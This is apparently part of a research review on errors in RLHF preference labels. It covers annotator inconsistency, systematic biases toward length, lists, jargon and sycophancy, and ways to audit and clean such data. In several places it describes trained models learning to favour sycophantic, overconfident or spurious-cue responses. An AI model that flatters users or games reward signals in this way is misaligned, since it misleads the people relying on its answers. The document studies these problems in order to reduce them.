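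### Annotators who lose track of their own choices

An annotator with no settled preference may label a pair almost arbitrarily or follow whatever the interface makes salient. Both make the label unstable, but only following the interface produces systematic errors. Wu's experiment, in which annotators did not object to 91% of 200 swapped choices, is the best-known evidence that such labels are unstable.

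In one trial, the user had asked why Lucifer is called the morning star. The participant chose a response that explained the link with the planet Venus. The next page showed the other response, which claimed that Lucifer is a planet, and the participant praised it as specific and accurate.

Most participants did not go that far. Wu used language models to sort the written justifications by which response they described, and then checked the results by hand:

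| What the justification described | Trials | Share |
|---|---|---|
| The swap itself: the participant objected | 18 | 9.0% |
| The response the participant had really chosen | 69 | 34.5% |
| The substituted response | 42 | 21.0% |
| Neither, only vague praise | 71 | 35.5% |

In about a third of the trials, participants raised no objection but still gave reasons that fitted their real choice. In about a fifth, they clearly adopted the substituted response. Nine participants never objected during the task but described the manipulation in a questionnaire afterwards, so silence did not always mean they had missed it.

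The experiment's design also limits what we can conclude about labels. Wu swapped the responses after participants had chosen, on a separate page that showed only one response. An ordinary annotation platform would not record the substituted response as the preference. Wu notes that professional platforms often keep both responses in view, which would make a swap far easier to notice. The participants were crowd workers from the website Prolific, and professional annotators may behave differently. The experiment shows that people can be persuaded to justify the opposite choice, but it doesn't measure how often they would reverse their own choice, because Wu did not ask anyone to judge the same pair twice.

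A more informative result about label quality is that Wu's participants matched the existing HH-RLHF labels only 56.1% of the time. With 1,000 comparisons, the standard error is about 1.6 points, so agreement was better than chance, but not by much. All the responses were short, between 50 and 500 characters, which may have left participants with little to tell them apart. The 56.1% figure doesn't show whether the mismatches favoured one kind of response.

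### The same person, asked twice

In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) looked for cases where one person rated the same or nearly the same content more than once. They used PRISM, in which people score chatbot replies, and PluriHarms, in which people score how harmful a prompt is. Both datasets use a 100-point scale.

In 44 cases in PRISM, a person scored the same reply to the same prompt at least 15 points apart. The researchers judged that in 25 of them the content gave no plausible basis for a preference. One person, for example, gave the same reply to "Hello" scores of 10, 50 and 100. In another 14, the person could reasonably have weighed competing considerations differently each time. For instance, a neutral answer about whether a celebrity was a good role model might seem balanced on one day and evasive on another. The researchers selected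 these cases because the scores differed, so the proportions apply only to inconsistent ratings.

PluriHarms compared three pairs of prompts with the same meaning but different wording. People scored the two versions within 15 points of each other 70.8% of the time and more than 30 points apart 16.7% of the time. One person gave a request to sabotage a nuclear reactor's safety systems the maximum score in one wording and zero in the other. The study measured the size of these differences but not whether most people's scores moved in the same direction, so we can't tell whether the wording biased everyone or people were just inconsistent.

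Ghafouri and colleagues conclude that inconsistency in harm ratings leans towards permissive judgements rather than being symmetric noise. Their main evidence comes from comparing people. Those who were more consistent than the median rated prompts as more harmful, by 13.19 points on average, and the correlation between a person's inconsistency and their average harm score was −0.65. Removing the least consistent people reversed the majority verdict on harmfulness for 18.6% of prompts.

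Random answering could produce the same result. Suppose that a consistent person gives a harmful prompt 80. Someone who holds the same view but picks a number at random 40% of the time will average

0.6 × 80 + 0.4 × 50 = 68

which is 12 points lower, with no permissive leaning at all. Because the scale stops at 100, random errors on very harmful prompts mostly pull scores down. They would push scores up on harmless prompts, so the explanation works only if most of the prompts were fairly harmful. The scale's limit also affects the measure of consistency, since a person who gives every prompt 100 is perfectly consistent and has the highest possible harm score.

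The shift may matter less for preference pairs than for harm scores, because an error changes a preference label only if it affects the two responses differently. If a rater takes 13 points off both responses in a pair, the rater still prefers the same one.

Ghafouri and colleagues argue that inattention doesn't explain their results, because inconsistencies persisted among people who passed attention checks and varied with the wording and the type of content. Demographic, ideological and psychological traits explained little or none of the variation between people, so developers can't remove the problem by screening out particular groups.

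### Annotators under strain

*Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* proposes a source of systematic error that standard checks would miss. Under this hypothesis, annotators who work for long periods under distressing conditions begin to prefer responses that offer immediate comfort and unconditional validation over ones that briefly acknowledge the distress and then suggest what to do. Because many annotators share an employer, a schedule and a stream of upsetting material, their preferences could shift together, and they would still agree with one another.

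The paper's evidence covers only the first part of this chain. Researchers and journalists have documented psychological strain, high workloads and poor support among content moderators and people who label unsafe material. There is much less public evidence about people who rank responses. They might carry over strain from safety work for the same contractor, or experience it when ranking responses to prompts about abuse or self-harm, but public records rarely show who did which tasks.

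| Step in the argument | Status |
|---|---|
| Moderation and safety labelling have caused sustained strain | Documented |
| People who rank responses work under similar conditions | Plausible, with little direct evidence |
| Strain shifts their choices towards comforting responses | Proposed |
| The shift is similar across annotators | Proposed, and nobody has measured the correlation |
| Reward models learn the shift and training enlarges it | Follows from the mathematics if the earlier steps hold |

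The hypothesis predicts that an annotator's taste for validating responses grows with exposure to distressing content, which only companies with records of individual annotators can check. It also predicts that the effect is strongest on prompts about grief or loneliness and nearly absent on factual questions. Anyone can look for that difference in a model's output, but finding it would not identify the cause, since a developer might have trained the model to be comforting on purpose. The planned pilot study, which compares three versions of one open model, would only show whether the proposed measures of comforting language work.

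### Disagreement that isn't error

The strongest evidence that annotators often disagree for reasons other than mistakes comes from *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024). The researchers obtained the individual judgements behind MultiPref (about 10,000 pairs, four annotators each) and HelpSteer2 (about 12,000 pairs, three to five annotators each), which had previously published only combined labels. Even after the researchers set aside pairs where every preference was slight, annotators disagreed about which response was better on 39% of pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2. On 11% of pairs in MultiPref and 15% in HelpSteer2, some annotators strongly preferred one response and others strongly preferred the other.

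Three of the researchers then examined samples of these pairs and assigned likely reasons for the disagreement. A pair could have several.

| Likely reason for the disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| How long or detailed the answer should be | 38% | 44% |
| Formatting | 20% | 32% |
| The prompt allowed more than one reading | 20% | 22% |
| Taste, as in creative writing | 14% | 22% |
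| How much expertise to assume | 10% | 10% |
| Two different ways of refusing a request | 20% | 0% |
| Mistakes or hallucinations in a response | 14% | 24% |

More than 75% of the disagreements involved matters such as style, complexity or an ambiguous prompt, and Zhang and colleagues attribute most disagreement to individual taste. For a question about whether gold or silver makes a better gift, one annotator may prefer a 350-word answer and another a 50-word answer, and neither is wrong.

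The last row of the table records pairs in which a response contained a mistake, not pairs in which an annotator made one. Some annotators may have missed the response's mistake, and others may have weighed it differently. *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* seems to rely on this category for its estimate of pure error. The true share of disagreements caused by annotator error could be higher or lower.

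The categories also don't distinguish taste from bias. Suppose one annotator reads both answers and picks the shorter because it is correct, while another skims them and picks the longer because it looks thorough. A researcher who sees only the answers and the two choices could reasonably record this as a disagreement about length. Zhang and colleagues accept that annotators prefer longer responses in aggregate, but add that individuals often differ on how much detail they want. When both are true of a dataset, a reward model that gives each response a single score learns the aggregate preference.

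### What share is systematic?

Annotators contradict themselves more on some kinds of content than on others, and their disagreements cluster around recognisable features of the responses. Most errors in preference data are therefore probably systematic in the broad sense, but a developer can't infer from this how many of them are directional.

No published study estimates that share. The nearest figure is the 75% from *Diverging Preferences*. If it applies equally to both datasets, style, complexity or an ambiguous prompt contributed to disagreements on about 29% of all pairs in MultiPref and 18% in HelpSteer2. These are disagreements rather than errors, and labels from people with opposite tastes partly cancel out.

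The Skywork labels allow a rough estimate of the errors that don't cancel out. If careful annotators would have split evenly on pairs where only one response used list formatting, then at least 15.5 of every 100 labels on those pairs are errors in favour of the list, because the actual annotators chose it 65.5% of the time. For jargon, the same calculation gives 4.4. The true numbers are lower, possibly zero, if lists and jargon often accompany better answers, and higher if careful annotators would have preferred the plainer response.

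A 4-point bias toward jargon-laden responses is much smaller than the noise rates of 20 to 40%, but it gives those responses a log-odds advantage of 0.18. Reinforcement learning amplified a smaller advantage, 0.12, in the sycophancy example.

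## Which annotation errors should quality control look for, and how?

Quality control should look first for errors that consistently favour one kind of response, because more labels don't remove them and agreement between annotators doesn't reveal them. The most direct way to find them is to have experts re-judge a sample of pairs and count how often the original labels wrongly favoured each kind of response. Random errors matter too, but developers can make up for them with more data, up to a point.

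### Why agreement is a poor target

Suppose one response in each pair is better, and two annotators each mislabel 20% of pairs. If their errors are independent, both are right on 64% of pairs and both are wrong on 4%, so they agree on 68%. If they make the same errors, perhaps because both pick the longer response when unsure, they agree on every pair even though their labels are just as inaccurate.

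Dropping the pairs on which annotators disagree can strengthen a directional error. In the earlier example of 10,000 pairs, the longer response is better in half, but annotators also pick it 20% of the time when the shorter one is better. With one annotator per pair, the longer response wins 60% of the labels. Suppose instead that two annotators judge every pair independently and the developer keeps only the pairs on which they agree. They agree on all 5,000 pairs in which the longer response is better. On the other 5,000, both pick the shorter response 3,200 times, both pick the longer one 200 times, and they disagree 1,600 times. The filter cuts the share of wrong labels from 10% to 2.4%, but the longer response now wins 5,200 of the remaining 8,400 pairs, or 62%, because the shorter response was better in every discarded pair. A reward model that could recognise the better answer in every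 pair would still benefit from the cleaner labels, but one that has to fall back on length would rely on it more.

*Omni-Reward* (2025), a benchmark for reward models, used this kind of filter to remove the 15% of samples on which its annotators, a small group of PhD students, could not reach a consensus. It reports a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.701, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The students judged each sample against a written criterion, so their disagreements are better evidence of mistakes than disagreements about general helpfulness would be.

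Agreement statistics can also conflict. In *Play Favorites* (2025), a study of language models that judge their own outputs, three trained annotators scored each response. All three agreed 81% of the time, but the average alpha was only 0.28. Alpha can be low despite high agreement when most items get the same score, because chance alone then produces a lot of agreement. The study also removed annotators who repeatedly failed attention checks and compared the labels with those that a separate, more expert team gave to 210 randomly chosen items. Of these checks, only the expert comparison can expose a mistake that all the ordinary annotators share, provided the experts don't share it too.

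Some errors don't come from annotators. Wu recounts that UltraFeedback contained a scoring bug, which people found only by inspecting the data by hand, months after the dataset's release. Correcting the ratings changed the preferred response in nearly half of the examples.

### What it costs to fix each kind of error

Under the data-cost formula, a label on a close pair is worth 36% of a clean label when 20% of labels are wrong at random, and 64% when 10% are. Cutting the random error rate from 20% to 10% is therefore equivalent to collecting about 1.8 times as many labels on close pairs, and about 2.6 times as many on pairs that careful annotators decide 95 to 5. Collecting more labels does not make up for a directional error. The table compares a developer's options in each case. The correct value in the last column is zero.

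| What the developer does | Value of the data on close pairs, if 20% of labels are wrong at random | Log-odds advantage of longer responses, if annotators pick them wrongly 20% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Collects one label per pair | 1 | 0.41 |
| Doubles the number of pairs | 2 | 0.41 |
| Halves the error rate | 1.8 | 0.20 |
| Takes a majority of three annotators with independent errors | 1.7 | 0.21 |
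| Takes a majority of three annotators who make the same errors | 1 | 0.41 |

Having three annotators label each pair triples the labelling cost. If errors are random, this makes the data 1.7 times as valuable, while labelling three times as many pairs once each would make it 3 times as valuable for the same money, if new prompts and responses cost little. Repeated labels are better value against a directional error that annotators make independently, because a majority vote halves it. Voting helps only on pairs where fewer than half of the annotators make the mistake, and it makes the wrong label more likely where most of them do.

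### What confidence-based cleaning catches and misses

Most automatic cleaning methods look for labels that contradict a model's predictions. Like RIME in the robot experiments, they can find random errors on clear-cut pairs but not on close ones.

Yeh and Li (2025), in *Clean First, Align Later*, compared 13 ways of cleaning preference data in a benchmark presented at the NeurIPS conference. They cleaned four datasets with each method, trained Llama-3-8B on the results with DPO, and scored its responses using a reward model that had played no part in the cleaning. The methods fell into three groups:

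- A language model, GPT-4o, scored both responses, and the researchers treated a label as suspect if the rejected response scored higher.
- Reward models did the same. In one version, eight models trained on the dataset itself supplied an average margin, as in the experiments of Wang and colleagues, and the pairs with the smallest margins were suspect. In another, six public reward models voted.
- Rules of thumb selected pairs by the complexity or variety of their prompts, or by how much the prompt helped a model predict the response.

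The researchers then either removed the suspect pairs or flipped their labels. The table gives the average score of the trained model's responses for the main methods:

| Cleaning method | HH-RLHF | UltraFeedback | SafeRLHF | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.00 | 4.11 | 6.32 | 6.51 |
| GPT-4o, remove | 6.11 | 4.19 | 6.93 | 5.66 |
| GPT-4o, flip | 5.77 | 3.99 | 5.75 | 5.30 |
| Smallest margins, remove | 6.33 | 3.89 | 6.48 | 6.53 |
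| Smallest margins, flip | 5.25 | 4.11 | 6.13 | 5.21 |
| Majority of six reward models, remove | 7.29 | 4.25 | 8.48 | 6.83 |
| Majority of six reward models, flip | 7.01 | 4.03 | 3.18 | 5.46 |

Removing the pairs whose labels a majority of the six reward models disagreed with gave the highest score on every dataset. Across all the methods that Yeh and Li tried both ways, removing pairs beat flipping their labels in 16 of 20 comparisons. On SafeRLHF, flipping halved the score. Yeh and Li read 50 of the HelpSteer2 pairs that the vote had marked as unreliable and found that many had poor prompts, such as a bare greeting or a request to describe products without any product data. The responses to such prompts are generic or invented, so neither label is useful. Flipping also spoils some labels that were right.

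Yeh and Li's average scores don't support a single best share of pairs to remove, although they put it at 20 to 30%. For the two methods they tested at several rates, the best rate ranged from 10 to 40% depending on the dataset. On UltraFeedback, removing the pairs with the smallest margins lowered the score at every rate. Majority voting also helped less or lowered scores in some other settings. With CPO, another training method, it lowered the score on HelpSteer2 from 6.92 to 4.31.

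The benchmark can't show how many wrong labels each method found or how many correct ones it discarded, because nobody knows which labels in these datasets are wrong. Yeh and Li acknowledge this and suggest building a benchmark with partly verified labels.

Confidence-based cleaning is likely to miss errors that the model has already learned. If biased labels have given longer responses an advantage of 0.41, and the shorter response in one pair is really better by 0.2, the reward model scores the longer one 0.21 higher. Cleaning would then flag a correct label for that pair and keep a wrong one. Removing the flagged labels would discard the evidence against the bias. Outside judges help only if they don't share the bias, and the reward models that Bharadwaj and colleagues tested favoured jargon and vagueness more than people did. In the benchmark, a reward model also scored the final responses,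 so the results would not have revealed a bias common to reward models.

*Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) reports that its early annotations by language models had strong biases, which differed from one model to another. Reward models trained on a mix of pairs with opposite preferences tended to learn spurious cues such as text format.

### Tracing directional errors from a few trusted pairs

A small set of trusted labels provides a reference that doesn't depend on the rest of the data. Min, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Impact of Human Feedback via Influence Functions*, used such a set to search for labels biased towards length or sycophancy. An influence function estimates how the loss on the trusted pairs would change if one training pair counted slightly more. For training pair i, the estimate is

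influence of i = −g(trusted) · H⁻¹ · g(i)

Here g(i) is the gradient of the pair's loss, which measures how the loss changes with each of the model's weights, and g(trusted) is the gradient of the loss on all the trusted pairs together. H describes the curvature of the training loss, and its inverse converts a gradient into how far the weights would move. If the influence is positive, counting the pair more heavily in training would make the model worse on the trusted pairs, so its label is suspect.

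The calculation requires a trained reward model, one gradient for each training pair, and an approximation of H⁻¹, which is too large to compute exactly. Min and colleagues reduced the computation by compressing each gradient from 42 million numbers to about 65,000. For 100,000 pairs, computing and compressing the gradients took 11.1 hours, and calculating the influence scores took another 92 seconds. An earlier method took 28.8 hours in total.

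They tested the method on 15,000 pairs from the helpfulness part of HH-RLHF. For the length experiment, they took a random 20% of the pairs and flipped the label wherever the shorter response had won, which changed 6.56% of all labels. This reproduces the biased annotators in the 10,000-pair example. For the sycophancy experiment, GPT-4o and Gemini-1.5-Pro rated how much each response flattered or agreed with the user. They then flipped 4.17% of the labels, in pairs where the winner was slightly less sycophantic than the loser. The trusted set for length had 2,629 pairs won by the shorter response, and the one for sycophancy had 171 pairs won by the less sycophantic response.

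They trained a reward model based on Llama-3-8B on each corrupted dataset and measured how well several scores separated flipped labels from unflipped ones. They used AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen flipped pair gets a more suspicious score than a randomly chosen unflipped one. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5.

| Score used to find flipped labels | AUC, length | AUC, sycophancy |
|---|---|---|
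| Influence on the trusted pairs | 0.800 | 0.711 |
| Reward model's confidence in the label | 0.616 | 0.585 |
| Reward model's uncertainty about the pair | 0.589 | 0.533 |
| Distance from the trusted pairs as a group | 0.576 | 0.560 |
| Distance from the nearest trusted pairs | 0.582 | 0.533 |

Confidence, which most automatic cleaning relies on, did little better than guessing. Influence functions also beat asking GPT-4o and Gemini-1.5-Pro which response was more helpful, though GPT-4o came close on length.

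An AUC of 0.8 is still too low for automatic correction. To catch 80% of the length flips, the method would also have to flag 33.6% of the unflipped labels. In a dataset of 15,000 pairs with 984 flipped labels, it would catch 787 of them but also flag about 4,700 unflipped labels, so only one in seven flagged labels would be flipped. The highest-ranked pairs contain a much higher share of errors, so the ranking is more useful for deciding which pairs people review first.

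Min and colleagues tried this on the original HH-RLHF labels. Four people, two of whom co-wrote the paper, judged the 100 highest-ranked pairs and 100 randomly chosen pairs without seeing the labels.

| Pairs reviewed | Label wrong | Label right | Tie |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top 100 for length | 47 | 38 | 15 |
| Random 100, length experiment | 13 | 69 | 18 |
| Top 100 for sycophancy | 55 | 36 | 9 |
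| Random 100, sycophancy experiment | 33 | 59 | 8 |

The ranking raised the share of wrong labels from 13% to 47% for length and from 33% to 55% for sycophancy. Flipping the labels on the top 100 length pairs would have corrected 47 labels and made 38 correct ones wrong, so a person should check each pair before its label is flipped.

The researchers also retrained reward models after flipping the top-ranked labels. In the sycophancy experiment, flipping 6.26% of the labels raised accuracy from 55.6% to 71.9% on pairs where the less sycophantic response had won, and lowered it from 74.0% to 68.0% on pairs where the more sycophantic one had won. Overall accuracy, weighted by the size of the two sets, rose from 64% to 70%. In the length experiment, accuracy rose from 49.9% to 64.1% where the shorter response had won and fell from 44.9% to 38.1% where the longer one had. Overall accuracy was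 47% before the flips, 49% after them and 49% for a model trained on the original labels. None of the length models ranked the full validation set better than guessing, so the results show a shift towards favouring short responses but no clear gain in quality.

The choice of trusted pairs decides which labels the method treats as errors. When Min and colleagues used only pairs that the longer response had won, the AUC for length fell to 0.202, which means the method generally rated flipped labels as less suspicious than unflipped ones. Mixing pairs won by longer and shorter responses still worked, though not as well as using only pairs won by the shorter response. The trusted set can be small, since performance levelled off at about 50 pairs for length and 100 for sycophancy. But the pairs should come from the same kind of data as the labels being checked, because 145 trusted pairs from HelpSteer2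 gave an AUC of only 0.620 on HH-RLHF, about the same as using the reward model's confidence to find errors.

A list of suspect labels made with one model may also not suit another. *Towards Understanding Valuable Preference Data for Large Language Model Alignment* reports that a pair that benefits one model may harm another, and that ordinary influence functions exaggerate some scores. This is another reason to have people check suspect labels instead of deleting them automatically, since a corrected label stays correct whichever model a developer trains next.

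In a simulation, Min and colleagues used influence scores to correct an annotator's judgement. A simulated expert and novice both rated responses by a weighted sum of correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity, but the expert penalised verbosity and the novice rewarded it. The expert labelled 432 pairs, and influence scores based on those labels showed which of the novice's 8,218 labels conflicted with the expert's judgement. Adjusting the novice's weights accordingly raised agreement with the expert, initially 73%, by 15.8%. Real annotators would be harder to correct, since they don't apply fixed weights and may disagree with the expert about how correct a response is.

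### An audit procedure

An audit for directional error can use ordinary annotation tools and a few hundred expert judgements:

1. Shuffle the order in which annotators see the two responses, and record it.
2. List the features that might sway annotators, such as length, lists, jargon and agreement with the user. For each one, group the pairs by whether the label favours the response with more of the feature or the one with less.
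3. Draw a random sample from each group, and have experts judge the pairs without seeing the labels. Let them record ties.
4. Estimate how often annotators err in each direction.
5. Repeat the comparison by annotator, session and topic.
6. Train reward models on copies of the data with extra flips, to see how much errors of each kind would matter.

Randomizing the order of the two responses turns position bias into random error, and recording that order makes the bias measurable. Without the bias, the first-listed response should win half of the labels. If it wins 60%, annotators pick it wrongly in about 20% of the cases where the second response is better.

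Now suppose that a dataset has 100,000 pairs in which one response is clearly longer, and that the longer response wins 60,000 of them. Experts re-judge 400 pairs from each group. They prefer the shorter response in 80 of the 400 pairs labelled for the longer one (20%), and the longer response in 32 of the 400 labelled for the shorter one (8%). Scaled up, these rates give the following estimates:

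| | Experts prefer longer | Experts prefer shorter | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label favours longer | 48,000 | 12,000 | 60,000 |
| Label favours shorter | 3,200 | 36,800 | 40,000 |
| Total | 51,200 | 48,800 | 100,000 |

About 15% of the labels are wrong, and the errors strongly favour longer responses. Annotators pick the longer response 24.6% of the time when the shorter one should win (12,000 of 48,800), but pick the shorter response only 6.3% of the time when the longer one should win (3,200 of 51,200). The longer response wins 60% of the labels but should win 51.2%, an estimate with a standard error of about 1.3 points from the sample size. The same sample could barely detect a tilt of 3 points, the size of the shift in the example from *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*.

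The 20% and 8% are shares of each group of labels, and these shares can differ even when errors are random. If the longer response deserved to win 60% of pairs and 10% of labels flipped at random, 6.9% of the labels for the longer response would be wrong and 14.3% of those for the shorter. An auditor who compared these figures would wrongly conclude that annotators favoured short answers. The auditor should instead divide the number of pairs each response wrongly lost by the number it deserved to win, which gives 10% for both.

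If experts misjudge 5% of pairs at random, the audit would estimate that 18.7% of labels are wrong instead of 15.2%, but the estimated excess of errors in favour of length would barely change, from 8,800 labels to 8,920. Random expert errors therefore have little effect on the measured tilt towards length. If the experts also favour longer responses, the audit would miss part of the tilt, so they should explicitly check each response's facts and whether it follows instructions before choosing. No label on a tied pair is wrong, but if annotators choose the longer response in 70% of ties, they are favouring length when quality gives them no reason to choose.

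The two rates also allow a correction. If a is the rate of errors towards the longer response and b the rate of errors towards the shorter one, the share that the longer response should win is

(observed share − a) / (1 − a − b)

In the example, this is (0.60 − 0.246) / (1 − 0.246 − 0.063), or 51%. Treating the same 15.2% of wrong labels as random errors would give 64%.

In *CleanRM*, Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026) build a training method on the same formula but estimate a and b separately for each example. They note that noisy labels alone generally don't identify these rates, so they also use a few expert-checked labels. A neural network estimates the rates, and the formula uses them to convert each noisy label into an estimate of the true one. Training adjusts the network until the corrected examples resemble the expert-checked examples in both content and label. The reward model then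 trains on a corrected loss that equals the clean loss on average if the estimated rates are right and add up to less than one. The labels mark single responses as good or bad, as likes and clicks do, so the method would need adapting to preference pairs.

### Checks by annotator and session, and a flip test

An audit can identify a bias without identifying its source, so the next step is to compare annotators. Ghafouri and colleagues found no separate group of bad annotators in the harm ratings they studied. Most people were more consistent than random answering, and inconsistency varied gradually across them. Any cutoff for removing inconsistent annotators would therefore be arbitrary, and removing them would not correct a bias that consistent annotators hold. A better check is to give everyone the same set of expert-judged pairs and compare the direction of each person's errors. Annotators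 who know the result can then adjust their judgement.

*Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* also suggests checking for drift over time, because annotators under the same strain could drift together without disagreeing. It suggests looking within sessions, across topics, and around events such as a change in the guidelines, using timestamps and the share of distressing prompts each person has recently seen. Stable choices, after allowing for changes in topic, model and guidelines, would count against the paper's hypothesis. A single session gives little evidence, because with 100 labels the share that favours longer responses has a standard error of 5 points. Comparing the first and last 25 labels of each session, pooled over 400 sessions, gives a standard error of about 0.7 points, small enough to reveal a modest drift.

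In the flip test, a developer follows Wu's recipe on their own dataset, training on copies with increasing shares of swapped labels. The results can indicate whether reducing random error would be worth the money. Cutting random error from 20% to 10% makes every majority's lead a third larger, and flipping an additional 12.5% of the labels makes it a quarter smaller, which is the same ratio in reverse. If the additional flips barely lower a trained policy's win rate, cleaning the labels would probably barely raise it, because performance usually changes less as labels improve.

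A second set of runs should flip the same number of labels in one direction, as Min and colleagues did for length, with a comparison run that flips labels uniformly at random at the same rate. The developer should then measure the length of the trained policy's responses as well as the reward model's accuracy, because accuracy alone may miss the bias.

### Objections

Random errors also shrink reward margins and weaken trained policies, so developers can't ignore them. If an audit finds that a third of the labels are wrong at random, fixing the guidelines or the task may well be more urgent than removing a small systematic error. If only 10 or 15% are wrong at random, buying more labels is a reasonable alternative.

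Length can also be a real merit, so an audit that treated every win for a longer response as an error would remove useful information. Experts have to judge each pair on its content. If they find that the longer response should win 60% of the time, and that annotators wrongly favor longer and shorter responses equally often, the labels are not biased. A reward model might still learn to reward length itself, as one could with jargon. Preventing that requires adding contrasting pairs, as Bharadwaj and colleagues did, rather than cleaning the labels.

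The most serious objection is that removing one bias can push a policy towards another. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct by reinforcement learning against a public reward model, with a penalty for each token in a response. Stronger penalties shortened the responses as intended, but other things changed too:

| Measure | No penalty | Strongest penalty |
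|---|---|---|
| Average length, in tokens | 204 | 170 |
| Average confidence stated by the model | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| Chance that a correct answer has higher stated confidence than a wrong one | 72% | 65% |
| Accuracy on TriviaQA, open-ended factual questions | 56% | 41% |

Accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test, did not change, and sycophancy did not change significantly. Training without the penalty left confidence and TriviaQA accuracy at the starting model's level, so the penalty caused the damage. A likely explanation is that short answers have less room for hedging and reward models tend to favour responses that sound confident.

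Lamparth and colleagues prove that scores on a fixed test set can't rule out that correcting a reward model will introduce a new bias or lower quality. They construct four starting models for which a corrected reward gets identical test scores. After training, one model improves without a new bias, one improves but gains a new bias, and two get worse. They also surveyed 30 published methods for removing reward-model biases. Five lowered quality in at least one setting, and none had enough evidence to show that it removed a bias without creating another.

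Their experiment changed the reward, not the labels. A length penalty lowers the score of every long answer, including those that need the length. Correcting a wrong label restores information about which response was better, so it should be safer, but it can have side effects. In Min and colleagues' sycophancy experiment, flipping suspect labels lowered accuracy on pairs where the more sycophantic response was better. Discarding pairs can also change which features predict the preferred response, as in the example of the two annotators.

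The remedy that Lamparth and colleagues recommend for reward corrections also suits label cleaning. A developer would run Best-of-N or a short period of reinforcement learning with the reward models from before and after cleaning, starting from at least two different language models. The developer should then compare the responses for correctness, length, stated confidence and sycophancy. This check can only reveal side effects on the features the developer measures.
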